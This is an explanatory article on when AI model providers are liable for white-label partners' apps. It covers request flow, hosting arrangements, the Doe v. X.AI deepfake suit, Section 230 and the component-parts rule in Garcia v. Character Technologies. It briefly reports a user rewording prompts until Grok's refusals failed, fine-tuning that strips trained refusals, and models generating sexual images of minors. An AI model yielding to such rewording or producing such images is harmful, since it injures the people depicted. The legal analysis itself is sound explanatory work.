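# When an AI model provider is liable for what white-label partners do with its model

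## What is a white-label AI product, and who controls each part of it?

A white-label product is made by one company and sold by another under the seller's own brand. With a white-label AI product, one company (the upstream provider, or simply the provider) usually trains a large model and lets other businesses use it. One of those businesses (the partner) builds an app on the model and offers the app to the public under the partner's own name. The customer pays the partner and may never have heard of the provider.

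The arrangement is common because one foundation model, a model trained on broad data, can serve many tasks. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes an app that transcribes and summarises doctors' visits. One organisation trains a language model, a second adapts it for medical use, and two unrelated hospitals supply the data for the adaptation. If a summary then leaves out an allergy, the patient has to work out which of at least four organisations should pay.

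### One request, step by step

When a person types a message into a wellness app's chat, for example, the app sends it over an encrypted connection to the partner's servers. Before the provider receives anything, the partner can read the message, store it with the person's account details, block it or rewrite it.

In *What's On Your Mind?*, Georgiou, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined this first leg in 25 popular Android apps for mental health and life coaching. They typed a marker phrase into the apps and tracked where it was sent. In the five apps that they could fully operate and whose traffic they could decrypt, the phrase went to the app's own servers. Traffic from a phone shows only this first stop, so an outsider cannot see whether the partner's server then forwards the message to an AI company.

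Next, the partner's server assembles the request for the model by joining the user's message to a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the user normally never sees. The system prompt may give the chatbot a name and a manner, rule out certain topics, or forbid any mention of the underlying model. The partner may also add earlier messages and run a filter, a program that checks text for things such as signs of self-harm. These choices can make two apps built on the same model behave quite differently.

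The server then sends the whole package to the provider through an API, a programming interface that lets one company's software use another's. It also sends a key, a secret string that identifies the partner's account. The provider can read the system prompt and the message, unless it has agreed not to or has designed its service to prevent it. It can log both, run its own filters and reject the request. It generally cannot tell who the user is, because the key belongs to the partner, though some partners include an anonymous user number. The provider also cannot see the app's advertising or its age check.

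The model produces a reply on the provider's machines. The refusals that the provider trained into the model, and any filter it runs on the output, act as safeguards at this stage. Only the provider can change the underlying model, and a change can affect many partners at once. Hopkins and colleagues point out that an upstream update can break downstream products, sometimes in ways that the downstream company cannot reverse.

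Finally, the reply goes back to the partner's server, where the partner can check, edit, store or discard it before the app displays it. The provider can't see what happens to the reply after sending it. If the user posts the reply or acts on it, the partner may learn of the consequences through a complaint, but the provider will usually learn of them only if somebody works out whose model it was.

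The provider can also cancel the partner's key. This stops harmless and harmful uses alike for every user until the partner finds another model.

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe the same division in terms of knowledge. The developer knows the model's limits and typical failures but not how people will use it. The company that adapts the model is often smaller and less technically capable, yet it shapes the product for the setting where harm occurs. Users know their own purposes. A fourth party, the recipient, experiences the result but had no part in producing it. Reed and colleagues conclude that placing the whole burden on one party would make it liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. This is only partly convincing for a provider that runs the model itself, because the text of every request passes through its machines.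 The provider is missing mostly context, some of which it could ask for.

### Four ways to supply a model

The arrangement just described is hosted access, in which the model stays on servers the provider controls. Three other common arrangements change what the provider can see and stop.

| Arrangement | Who runs the model | What the provider can see | What the provider can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
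| Hosted access | The provider | Prompts and outputs, sorted by partner account | A single request or a whole account |
| Resale through a cloud platform or intermediary | The provider, the cloud company or another host | Often only the reseller's account, or nothing if the reseller hosts the model | The reseller's supply; a single partner only with the reseller's help |
| Model fine-tuned by the partner | The provider or the partner | Training examples and traffic if the provider hosts the tuned model | The tuned model, if the provider hosts it |
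| Open weights | The partner or any hosting company | Nothing, unless someone reports back | Nothing by technical means; it can only enforce its licence |

Resale puts another business between provider and partner. Some resale channels are well documented. Microsoft's cloud sells OpenAI's models, and the routing service OpenRouter passes requests to many different hosts and discloses where they go. *Forty Questions* (2026) tested 96 OpenRouter endpoints, the addresses at which a service accepts requests, by comparing their one-word answers with the known habits of each model. It identified 92 of them as the model on the label. One of the exceptions was labeled as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick but was Google's Gemma 4. The tests also showed that some models received text the caller had not sent, so a request can change on its way through an intermediary.

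In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", which belong to the grey part of the market. These services resell access to well-known models on the intermediary's own credentials, without documenting the route and often in countries that the provider does not serve. The researchers found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers, and individuals with no transparent identity ran 15 of them. They tested 24 endpoints at three of the services, and 11 failed a check of the model's identity. They caution that such checks are probabilistic and that the result does not extend to the other 14 services. Even so, somebody harmed by a product built on such a service might sue the wrong provider, because the model named on the invoice may not have produced the output.

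Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on one's own examples. A clinic software company might do it to teach a model medical shorthand. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, explain that such changes can raise risk by adding capabilities or by weakening the provider's safeguards. For example, a provider may train its model to refuse to give advice on acquiring chemical weapons, and a partner's later training could override that refusal, even if the partner intends no harm. Williams and colleagues add that providers are unlikely to predict every modification, while partners may lack the information about the original model needed to judge their own changes.

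Fine-tuning also makes it hard to separate what each contributor put into the model. Hopkins and colleagues compare the result to a blended soup rather than a set of Lego bricks. To learn whether a dangerous answer came from the provider's training or the partner's, a court may need to test the model before and after fine-tuning, which is possible only if someone kept both versions.

With open weights, the provider publishes the model files, and anyone can download, run and alter them. The provider does not receive the requests sent to the model and cannot cut off access by cancelling a key. The company that runs the files decides which filters to install and which records to keep. A partner can also combine arrangements by downloading open weights, fine-tuning them and selling hosted access to the result, which makes it a provider to others.

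### Whose model is it?

In March 2026, Cursor, a company that sells an AI coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2 and presented it as its own "frontier-level coding intelligence". The announcement didn't mention that Cursor had built it on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to VentureBeat, a developer found out within hours by routing Cursor's traffic through a local debugging server and reading the model's identifier in an outgoing request, and Cursor then confirmed the origin. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), a Cursor executive said that about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base and the rest from Cursor's own training. The product therefore combined Moonshot's work with Cursor's, and most users had no way of knowing this, even though Cursor's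 customers are programmers.

Apple disclosed who supplies the model behind its new Siri, but the division of control is still hard to grasp. Stan (2026) reported in *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* that in June 2026 Apple presented a new Siri that runs on a custom version of Google's Gemini. Apple executives insisted that this was not Gemini under another label. In an interview summarised in MacTechNews' *Federighi und Co. über die enge Google-Kooperation*, they said that Siri uses neither the Gemini app nor the model infrastructure that Google runs for its own customers, and that Apple neither stores requests nor has access to them. If that description is right, a user who knows that Google supplied the model still can't tell whether Google could see or stop a harmful request.

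Ordinary apps tend to disclose less than Apple did. Of the 25 apps that Georgiou and colleagues studied, 14 said in their privacy policies that outside AI companies process user data, but only five named the companies. The other nine used phrases such as "AI services". The sample is small and covers English-language apps in the US store, but people confide trauma and suicidal thoughts in these apps, so one might have expected their developers to take more care than others.

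In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) gathered 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to early September 2026. They used a language model to read each record and the linked news articles and identify who held each of three positions, with checks by a second model and a human coder. The "deployer" used the system under its own authority. The "provider", a term they take from the EU AI Act, developed the system and put it on the market under its own name. The "upstream provider" supplied the part that failed or through which the harm occurred. Under these definitions, a partner with a rebranded app can count as the "provider", and the company behind the model as the "upstream provider".

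The study matched 1,901 incidents to US securities filings, mainly to test whether companies had warned investors about the kinds of harm that later happened. It gives no overall figure for how often an upstream provider could be identified. In a robustness check, counting upstream providers added 53 incidents, for a total of 1,954, chiefly through Alphabet (11), Meta (10), Amazon (7) and NVIDIA (6).

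The count of 53 includes an incident only if the upstream supplier had the necessary US filings and the incident was not already in the set, so it is not the total number of white-label harms. OpenAI is excluded because it is a private company, although the paper links it to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. The paper also covers 3,828 incidents of malicious use, a category that includes fraud and sexual deepfakes of real people. In 1,706 of these, or about 45 per cent, no provider or deployer is named in the records. If nobody has identified the product, it is unlikely that anyone has traced the model behind it. But the databases rely largely on press coverage, and a court can order companies to hand over records that journalists never see.

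### The legal terms

Identifying the provider of a model is not enough to make that provider liable. Liability rules differ by country and kind of harm, but four terms recur.

Direct liability is liability for one's own wrongful act or defective product. A provider that carelessly switched off its filters might face a direct claim, even if a partner's customer typed the harmful prompt.

Product liability holds manufacturers and sellers of a defective product responsible for the injury it causes, often without proof that they were careless. It is a form of direct liability because the claim concerns the defendant's own product.

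Secondary liability is liability for a wrong somebody else committed. One form is aiding and abetting, which requires that the defendant knowingly gave the wrongdoer substantial help.

Vicarious liability is a kind of secondary liability based on the defendant's control over the wrongdoer. It doesn't require proof that the defendant knew about the wrong. In the standard example, an employer is liable for an employee's negligent driving on the job. In copyright law, the defendant must also have profited from the wrong.

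### The photo app

We can compare these rules using an invented case. A large provider hosts an image model and sells access to it through an API. A company of half a dozen people in another country builds a photo-editing app on the model, gives the app a name and logo, and sells subscriptions worldwide. Users upload a picture and type what they want changed. Most ask for a new background or a different haircut, but some upload photographs of classmates or colleagues and ask for sexual images.

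A woman discovers that such an image of her is circulating, with the app's watermark in the corner. The app company has few assets and no office in her country, so a judgment against it may be worth very little. She would rather sue the provider, which has money and a local address. A lawsuit against xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has brought this kind of dispute to court.

The provider will answer that it has never heard of her or the user, that its contract with the partner forbids sexual images of real people, and that the partner designed the app, wrote its instructions and advertised it. She will reply that the provider's machines generated the image, that its filters let the request through, and that it could have noticed a run of similar requests under one partner's key. Whether anyone noticed depends on what the provider logged and whether its staff looked at the logs.

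## Is the harm the partner's act or the provider's own?

Three Tennessee teenagers filed the lawsuit against xAI, *Doe v. X.AI Corp.*, in federal court in San José, California, on 16 March 2026. They allege that a man one of them knew used a phone app to turn ordinary photographs of them into sexual images, and that the app, made by another company, ran on xAI's Grok. They did not sue the app's maker. The *Class Action Complaint* (Martin, Chalos and colleagues, 2026) argues that xAI made the images itself.

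If a court accepts that argument, the provider is answering for its own act. The court then avoids much of the difficulty with white-label products, which is deciding when one company should answer for another.

### The server argument

A company has a strong reason to keep a proprietary model on servers it controls, since anyone who obtained a copy could pass it on. The lawyers therefore infer that xAI keeps Grok on its own servers even when it sells access to other businesses. If they are right, a request typed into a partner's app is processed on xAI's machines, where the model gradually refines visual noise into a picture. The user writes the prompt but doesn't control that process.

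The lawyers then match each stage to a verb in the federal law on child sexual abuse material. They argue that xAI "produces" the picture when the model generates it, "possesses" it while it sits on the server, and "distributes" it when the server sends it to the app. The original photographs were lawful (one showed a school homecoming, another a day at the beach), so on this account the material first became illegal on xAI's machines. The lawyers call the app company a "cut-out" that lets xAI profit while trying to shield itself from liability.

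This theory attaches liability to whoever runs the model, which isn't always the company that trained it. If a cloud company hosts a model on its own account, it looks like the producer. With open weights, the producer would be the app company or whoever hosts the weights for it.

The teenagers bring thirteen counts, and only some of them need the server argument.

| Type of claim | Counts | What xAI allegedly did |
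|---|---|---|
| Federal civil claims over child abuse images | 1. Production with intent to distribute; 2. Distribution; 3. Possession | Made, sent and held the images on its servers |
| Federal trafficking law | 4. Benefiting from a trafficking venture | Profited while knowing, or having reason to know, of the exploitation |
| California statutes | 5. Right of publicity; 6. Unfair competition | Used the girls' likenesses to sell subscriptions; ran an unlawful and unfair business |
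| Defective design | 7. Strict liability; 8. Negligence | Released an image model without adequate safeguards |
| Other negligence | 9. Negligent undertaking; 10. Negligence per se; 11. Negligent infliction of emotional distress | Failed to take due care in preventing abuse, and failed to report it as a statute requires |
| Intentional wrong | 12. Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Caused severe distress by outrageous conduct |
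| Harm to the public | 13. Public nuisance | Created a danger to the community at large |

Counts 1 to 3 involve the most money. A victim can claim $150,000 under the federal statute without proving the size of her loss, and the lawyers want to represent a class of "at least thousands". Even a class of one thousand could claim $150 million. The woman in the photo-app example could not use these three counts because she is an adult.

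They also require proof that xAI acted knowingly, and operating a server does not show that anyone knew what was in a particular picture. The lawyers argue that an image model that can make sexual pictures of adults cannot be prevented from making them of children, so a company that allows the first knows it will produce the second. Even if that is right, knowing that some users will make such images may not amount to knowingly producing these particular ones.

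### What the plaintiffs knew and what they inferred

In the teenagers' case, nearly every allegation connecting xAI to the app is made "on information and belief." American lawyers use this phrase when their client believes an allegation but cannot confirm it first-hand, often because the defendant holds the evidence.

Some of the other allegations concern public statements that anyone can check. xAI announced an API for its image and video generator, Grok Imagine, on 28 January 2026 and named customers including HeyGen and Invideo. It advertised a "spicy mode" and published instructions telling Grok that the words "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean someone is underage.

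The link between Grok and the pictures is second-hand. Police told the mother of Jane Doe 2, one of the plaintiffs, that the man had reached xAI's technology through an app on his phone. The lawyers allege on information and belief that the app, which they do not name, had licensed or otherwise bought access to Grok, that the pictures were generated on xAI's servers, and that xAI held them there before sending them on.

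The dates don't fit well either. The lawyers say the man made the images between late July and late December 2025, when police arrested him. The API announcement came a month after the arrest. xAI may have sold access earlier, or the app may have gone through a reseller, but the *Class Action Complaint* identifies neither route.

Much of the evidence about xAI's knowledge is also late. The lawyers cite an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok generated about three million sexualised images in the eleven days beginning 29 December, some 23,000 of which appeared to show children. For the months before, the lawyers rely mostly on xAI's marketing, such as an employee's post in July 2025 that the new video tool "can do nudity". The marketing is decent evidence that xAI should have expected trouble, but weaker evidence that it knew children's photographs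 were being altered.

Another problem is that the lawyers take most of their evidence from Grok's own consumer product. A partner normally writes its own system prompt, so the permissive instructions about teenagers may never have reached the model in this case. In the strict liability count, they also describe Grok as an app sold through Apple's and Google's stores, which is not how the man allegedly used it.

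### A different model behind the same app

In July 2026 the lawyers amended the complaint to add a second defendant, Stability AI, which makes the open-weight image generator Stable Diffusion. According to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026), they now allege that the app on the man's phone "relied on Stability AI's image-producing tools", almost the same wording they had used about Grok in March.

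So the app is now said to be built on Stability AI's model. It's less clear whether the three teenagers are still pursuing xAI. Lieff Cabraser, one of the two law firms representing them, describes separate nationwide classes for people whose childhood photographs were altered through Grok and people harmed through apps built on Stability AI's models. This suggests that the teenagers' claims have moved to Stability AI. An app can use more than one model, so both allegations could be true.

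If the March allegation was a mistake, the server argument fails for these three plaintiffs. The lawyers had reasoned that because Grok is proprietary, xAI's servers must have made the pictures. Stable Diffusion can run on anybody's servers, so the same reasoning can't show that the pictures were made on the servers of the company that trained it.

The episode also shows how hard it is to trace the model behind a brand, even in fairly good conditions. Police had arrested the man and searched his phone, and the plaintiffs had experienced lawyers, but it still took them almost four months to name Stability AI. Most victims would have only the picture. The app company's invoices and server logs could identify the provider, but a victim usually has to sue to get a court order for them. To sue, she has to name a defendant, so she may have to guess. If she guesses wrong, the provider she picks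 may spend months defending itself over another company's model, although once it learned the app's name, a provider that keeps records by partner account could check fairly quickly whether it had ever served the app.

### Hosted model against open weights

xAI is still a defendant, because the amended complaint added two plaintiffs whose abusers allegedly used Grok directly. Jane Doe 4's stepfather is said to have made about 7,000 sexual images from one photograph taken when she was about 11. The plaintiffs allege that xAI sent a single report about her to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for such reports. They say that the report contained only the original photograph and omitted the stepfather's IP address, and that xAI then ignored repeated requests from investigators.

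These allegations suit the server argument much better than the teenagers' did. There is no unnamed app in between, and the report suggests that xAI's systems detected at least one of the requests. The allegations don't involve a white-label product, but a ruling on them would matter for partners. If xAI "produced" Jane Doe 4's pictures, it's hard to see why it would not also produce the pictures that a partner's customer requests from the same servers. xAI would have to argue that it knows less about a partner's customers, which is a defence about knowledge and doesn't dispute that xAI produced the pictures.

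Another class action filed in August 2026 could strengthen the possession claim. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* reports an allegation that xAI reuses abusive outputs to train Grok. If that is true, xAI keeps these images for much longer than it takes to send them to a user.

None of this works against Stability AI when someone else runs its model. Stability AI then receives no request and holds no picture, so the plaintiffs have to rely on what it did before release. CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands* sets out their account. Stability AI allegedly trained its first version on data it knew included child abuse images. It added stronger safeguards in version 2.0, then rolled them back after users called the new restrictions "prude".

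Version 2.0 helps the plaintiffs because it suggests that Stability AI knew how to build a safer model. A research paper cited by Michigan Public provides some support for this. It found that a later Stability AI model produced a higher proportion of explicit content than version 2, and that version 2 was much less popular than the models before and after it. Stability AI calls any suggestion that safety is not a top priority "categorically wrong" and says it has robust safeguards.

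The plaintiffs will need to show which version of the model the app used. The alleged rollback matters only if the app ran a later version, while the allegation about abusive training data concerns early versions. The app's maker may also have retrained the model on pornography. If so, Stability AI could argue that its safeguards would have made no difference, because the app's maker would have removed them. The plaintiffs could answer that retraining takes effort, and that fewer such apps would exist if the model did not work for this purpose as released.

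The original complaint lists safeguards such as filtering the training data, screening prompts and checking each finished picture. A company that releases open weights can use only the ones that apply before release. It has fewer chances to prevent harm as a result, but it chose to release the weights.

### Does Section 230 cover what a model generates?

An American provider facing these claims will probably invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. Because of this law, a victim usually cannot sue a social network over a stranger's post. But a service that is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing content counts as a provider of that content, and the law does not protect it. To decide whether a service is responsible, courts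 ask whether it materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful.

Courts have applied Section 230 where a company only stores or carries other people's material. In July 2026 a judge dismissed a lawsuit against Apple over child abuse material on iCloud, according to The American Bazaar's *Court dismisses lawsuit against Apple* (2026). Another judge relied on Section 230 to rule against a California law that required platforms to remove election deepfakes. The judge said the platforms "don't have anything to do with these videos", as quoted in Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*.

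A September 2026 ruling comes closer to the white-label setting because it concerned other companies' apps. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports that a judge found Section 230 barred claims over fraudulent cryptocurrency apps in Google's store, though the plaintiffs may amend their complaint. However, Google distributed those apps, and nobody claimed that it generated what they displayed.

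Using AI does not by itself remove Section 230 protection. Bloomberg Law's *AI Content Moderation Protected by Platform Shield, Judge Says* (2024) describes a case in which X used a generative model to help suspend a user's accounts, and the judge held that the law covered the decision. In that case, the AI judged users' content and did not create any.

The closest ruling on content creation involves Meta, which investors accused of knowingly taking part in a stock scam advertised on its platforms. Atkins (2026) reports in *AI Tools May 'Disrobe' Meta Of Section 230 Shield, Judge Says* that the judge found a factual dispute over whether Meta's AI tools had materially contributed to the advertisements. The answer will depend on the evidence, but the ruling means a company can't count on early dismissal simply because a customer started the process.

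None of these rulings decides whether the company running an image model is responsible for its pictures. Section 230, as worded, looks like a poor defence for xAI. The user supplies a clothed photograph and an instruction, and the model adds the naked body, which is the unlawful part. xAI can reply that the user asked for that and that Grok is a tool, like photo-editing software. But someone using older software had to make the body themselves or find one to paste in. The defence would be stronger for a chatbot that merely repeated a user's defamatory sentence.

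A partner's involvement probably doesn't change this much. The provider could argue that the partner helped create the picture by writing the system prompt, but the phrase "in whole or in part" allows several companies to be responsible for the same picture. Congress also removed Section 230's protection against some civil trafficking claims in 2018, so part of the case might survive even if Section 230 otherwise applied. Stability AI is in a different position because the complaint against it concerns how it built and released a product, which is not much like publishing anyone's content.

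### xAI blames the user

xAI, which became SpaceXAI in July 2026, did not respond when reporters asked about the amended complaint. Its view of responsibility is clearest from a lawsuit it brought itself that month, against a user named Terry Harwood. The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* describes it as apparently the first case that an AI company has brought against a user over its own system's output.

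xAI alleges that Harwood opened several accounts under false identities and used Grok to turn non-sexual photographs into explicit images, in breach of its terms of service. It says that Grok refused at first and that Harwood kept rewording the prompts until some got through. Harwood faces separate criminal charges and had not publicly responded to xAI's claims.

In the same filing, xAI disclosed that it had suspended more than 52,000 accounts and sent more than 73,000 reports to NCMEC, leading to close to 250 arrests in 2026. The number of arrests per report is a poor measure of xAI's diligence, since several reports can concern one person and investigations take time. The plaintiffs in the San José case allege that police could not act on 90 per cent of xAI's reports because the reports lacked information about the user. If that is true, the number of reports overstates how much they helped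 police. Michigan Public notes that NCMEC has found insufficient detail in reports from many companies, and that the law did not require more.

The Harwood suit helps xAI by presenting the abuse as the work of a person who defeated its safeguards. It also weakens the March allegation that xAI used none of the industry's standard protections. But xAI has now told a court that its systems detect and refuse these requests, and that it reports them in large numbers, so it can hardly claim to be unaware of what people try to do with Grok.

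The approach is also harder to use with white-label products. xAI sued Harwood under terms it says he accepted when he opened his accounts. A partner's customer may have agreed only to the partner's terms, and has no xAI account to suspend.

Even xAI's agreements with its own users can be challenged. In August 2026 a California judge refused to send a Grok user's privacy suit to Texas. According to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*, the judge found that Grok's sign-up and chat screens did not give reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms.

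xAI has also attacked a Minnesota law that bans apps and websites from letting people create sexual images of others without consent. It argues, among other things, that the ban violates the right to free speech. In September 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes the judge's reasoning that a company facing irreparable harm would have acted sooner: the state enacted the ban on 7 May, and xAI sued on 27 July, five days before it took effect. A finding about delay does not settle the free-speech argument.

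### The rulings so far

The most recent San José rulings come from a separate class action in which four people accuse xAI of generating sexual images of them. Three of them use X, where Grok allegedly posted the altered pictures publicly. xAI tried to pause the case during related criminal proceedings and move it to Texas under X's terms, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that the judge refused both requests in late September 2026. The judge had already allowed the plaintiffs to remain anonymous, Kim (2026) reported in July in *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*.

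Those decisions concern where and how the case will proceed. In the teenagers' own case, there is no reported ruling yet on whether xAI or Stability AI must face trial, or on whether generating a picture on one's own servers counts as producing it.

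## Can a model be a defective part of someone else's product?

Stability AI did not run the phone app in the San José case, so the claim against it has to concern the model it released. For decades, courts have decided similar cases in which one company makes a part, such as a seat or a batch of silicone, and another builds it into a finished product that injures someone. They usually do not hold the maker of the part liable. Whether the developer of a foundation model gets the same protection depends on why courts protect part makers.

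### The component-parts rule

Many American courts follow section 5 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability. A Restatement is a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, and it binds no court until that court adopts it. Section 5 makes the seller of a part liable for harm from the finished product in two situations:

- The part is itself defective, and the defect causes the harm.
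- The seller "substantially participates" in integrating the part into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

California, where the San José plaintiffs are suing, has the same two branches in its standard jury instruction, *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule*.

*Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation*, a 2001 Tennessee Supreme Court case, is a good illustration. McArthur Davis, who worked at a microwave-oven factory in Memphis, was clearing scrap from a metal press when a colleague restarted the line and the press crushed Davis's hand. Each press had a light curtain, an infrared beam that stops the line when something breaks it. But the factory's layout put a robot in the path of the last press's beam, so the line could run only with that light curtain switched off. A federal trial court ruled for Komatsu, which made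 the presses, finding that they were not unreasonably dangerous when they left Komatsu's factory and that Komatsu was not responsible for the wider line. The federal appeal court then asked the Tennessee Supreme Court whether state law contained such a rule, and the Tennessee court adopted section 5.

Courts reason that without the rule, a supplier liable for every finished product would need experts in each customer's trade to check the customer's designs. They add that the expense could price a cheap, versatile part out of the market. So a supplier isn't liable merely because it could have foreseen the danger. In an earlier Tennessee case, a company sold a furnace knowing how the buyer planned to install it. The buyer left an open pit around the furnace, and a worker fell in. The court held that the furnace maker was not liable because the furnace itself worked properly.

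The related bulk-supplier defence protects a company from claims of failure to warn when it sells material in quantity to a business that repackages it. *The Buck Stops Here*, an article in the Florida Bar Journal, describes a classic case, *Shell Oil v. Harrison* (1982). Shell sold a toxic chemical in 30-gallon containers with warnings on them. Kerr-McGee diluted the chemical and sold it in one-gallon jugs under another name. A jug broke in a family's garage, and the family sued Shell over their exposure to the vapours. The appeal court held that Shell had no duty to warn the final users of a product that others had formulated, packaged and labelled.

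The sophisticated-buyer defence protects a supplier whose customer is better placed to understand the danger. A court applied this reasoning to a company that supplied silicone for breast implants, because the implant makers substantially changed the material and knew more about the risks of the finished product.

Neither defence fits every AI partner. A large medical software company may well understand its product's risks better than the provider does. The half-dozen people behind the photo app probably know less about how the image model fails than the company that trained it. *The Buck Stops Here* favours the component-parts rule but accepts that a supplier may lose its protection if it knows more about a danger than the customer does, or if the customer clearly doesn't know about it. The article also notes that courts have held suppliers liable for parts that have only one use or are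 dangerous in most of their uses.

Opponents of the rule argue that it can leave victims with nobody to sue when the maker of the finished product is insolvent. The article replies that this risk exists in most product cases and that courts should not keep a supplier in a lawsuit merely because it has money. This reasoning works against the woman in the photo-app example, who is suing the provider mainly because the partner cannot pay.

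### Google and Character.AI

In May 2025, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida applied the rule to a language model in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had become intensely attached to chatbots on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google.

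Google did not sell the app. According to Garcia, the founders had developed a language model called LaMDA at Google, which refused to release it in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had warned that people might read too much meaning into a chatbot's words. The founders began work on their start-up before leaving Google that November, and Garcia alleges, on information and belief, that the first version of their model was built at Google. In 2023 Google began supplying the start-up with cloud computing, including the specialised chips that ran the model. In August 2024, after Sewell's death, Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal to license the start-up's model and rehire the founders.

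Google argued that Garcia had not identified any Google component in the app. The judge agreed that the app's use of technology similar to what Google had made public would not make Google a supplier. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and that the app could not have existed without Google's chips. The judge found that this "considerable level of involvement" supported the claim that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models. Because Garcia had also alleged that the model's humanlike manner made the app defective and caused the death, the judge allowed the component-maker claim to proceed.

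The weakest step in the ruling is its reliance on chips. The official comment on section 5, which the Tennessee court quoted, says that technical services or advice about a part are not enough on their own to count as substantial participation. An app may need cloud computing to run, but it also needs electricity, and neither supplier necessarily has any say in the app's design. The allegation that Google contributed the underlying technology supports the ruling better.

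The judge also let Garcia pursue Google for aiding and abetting. Google's internal research into LaMDA's dangers could, if the allegations were true, show that Google knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product. The judge also considered whether Google's help was substantial, noting that Google had tailored its cloud services to Character Technologies' needs, whereas in a Supreme Court case about terrorists who used Twitter, Twitter had offered them the same service as everyone else.

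Google disputed the ruling. A spokesperson said the two companies were "entirely separate" and that Google had not created, designed or managed the app or any part of it, as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

When a defendant asks a judge to dismiss a case at this stage, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would support a claim. The ruling therefore let Garcia demand Google's internal documents and try to prove the allegations, but it did not establish that the app contained a Google model or that the model was defective. Other judges may find the reasoning persuasive, but they don't have to follow it. The court refused to certify an immediate appeal in July 2025, as the National Law Review noted, and the parties settled in January 2026 before any court decided who was right.

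The ruling is one trial judge's decision on untested allegations. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers, overstates it by saying it confirms that courts are extending design-based product claims to AI systems.

The case was also unusual. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman describes a "complex history" in which the start-up came out of Google and was then partly brought back into it. An ordinary API supplier has no such history with its partners, and thousands of them may use the same service on the same terms. But the supplier can't use Google's main defence, because its model answers every request and is therefore undoubtedly in the app.

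### Is a model a product?

Section 5 covers only products, and the Restatement defines a product mainly as a tangible thing sold for use. Other things, such as electricity, count if people buy and use them in a similar way. Courts have generally refused to treat words and ideas as products. In one case cited in *Garcia*, a court declined to apply strict liability to the text and pictures of Dungeons & Dragons.

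The Florida judge dealt with this by separating the app's design from its content. The judge treated Character.AI as a product for Garcia's complaints about things such as missing age checks, having no way to report problems, and characters programmed with human mannerisms, but not for her complaints about the ideas the characters expressed.

This distinction helps a supplier more than it helped Character Technologies. In a white-label app, the partner builds the age check and the reporting button, while the provider mostly supplies the words or pictures. The provider therefore often had no part in the features that are easiest to call a product. Human mannerisms are harder to attribute, since they can come from the provider's training or the partner's system prompt.

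How the provider supplies the model may also matter. Hosted access looks like a service, because the partner never receives the model. With open weights, the partner builds the model into its app much as it would a physical part. If courts relied on this distinction, product liability would apply more readily to open-weight providers, even though they have less control over how the model is used. The EU has avoided much of this argument by including software in its new product liability rules.

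AI companies still contest the point in American courts, mostly in cases about their own chatbots. In May 2026 Google asked a judge to dismiss a suit over the suicide of a man who had used Gemini. It argued that the claims were about the chatbot's output, for which product liability claims have consistently failed, according to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI argued ChatGPT cannot be a product in three suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University.

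The 2026 rulings reported so far were about other issues. In February a California court agreed to handle twelve suits against OpenAI together, according to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The proceeding is called *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), but the order covers how to manage the suits and does not find that ChatGPT is a product. In April OpenAI failed to stop a federal suit over a murder-suicide with an argument about a related case in state court, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

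A plaintiff can avoid part of this dispute by claiming negligence, which doesn't require a product. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features, although SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* notes that courts have yet to decide whether such features are products. In *Garcia*, the judge allowed the negligence claim because the defendants had allegedly created a foreseeable risk that they could control. A provider that hosts its model has some of that control. But claiming negligence doesn't always avoid the component-parts rule, since the family in the Shell case also claimed negligence and lost.

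The San José claim against Stability AI is the closest successor to *Garcia* because it targets the company behind someone else's app. Most of the other suits don't raise that issue. One that has moved to federal court in California concerns Gemini, which is Google's own product and carries its name. The parents blame Gemini on a school-issued Chromebook for their 13-year-old daughter's suicide plot, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*.

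### What would count as a defect?

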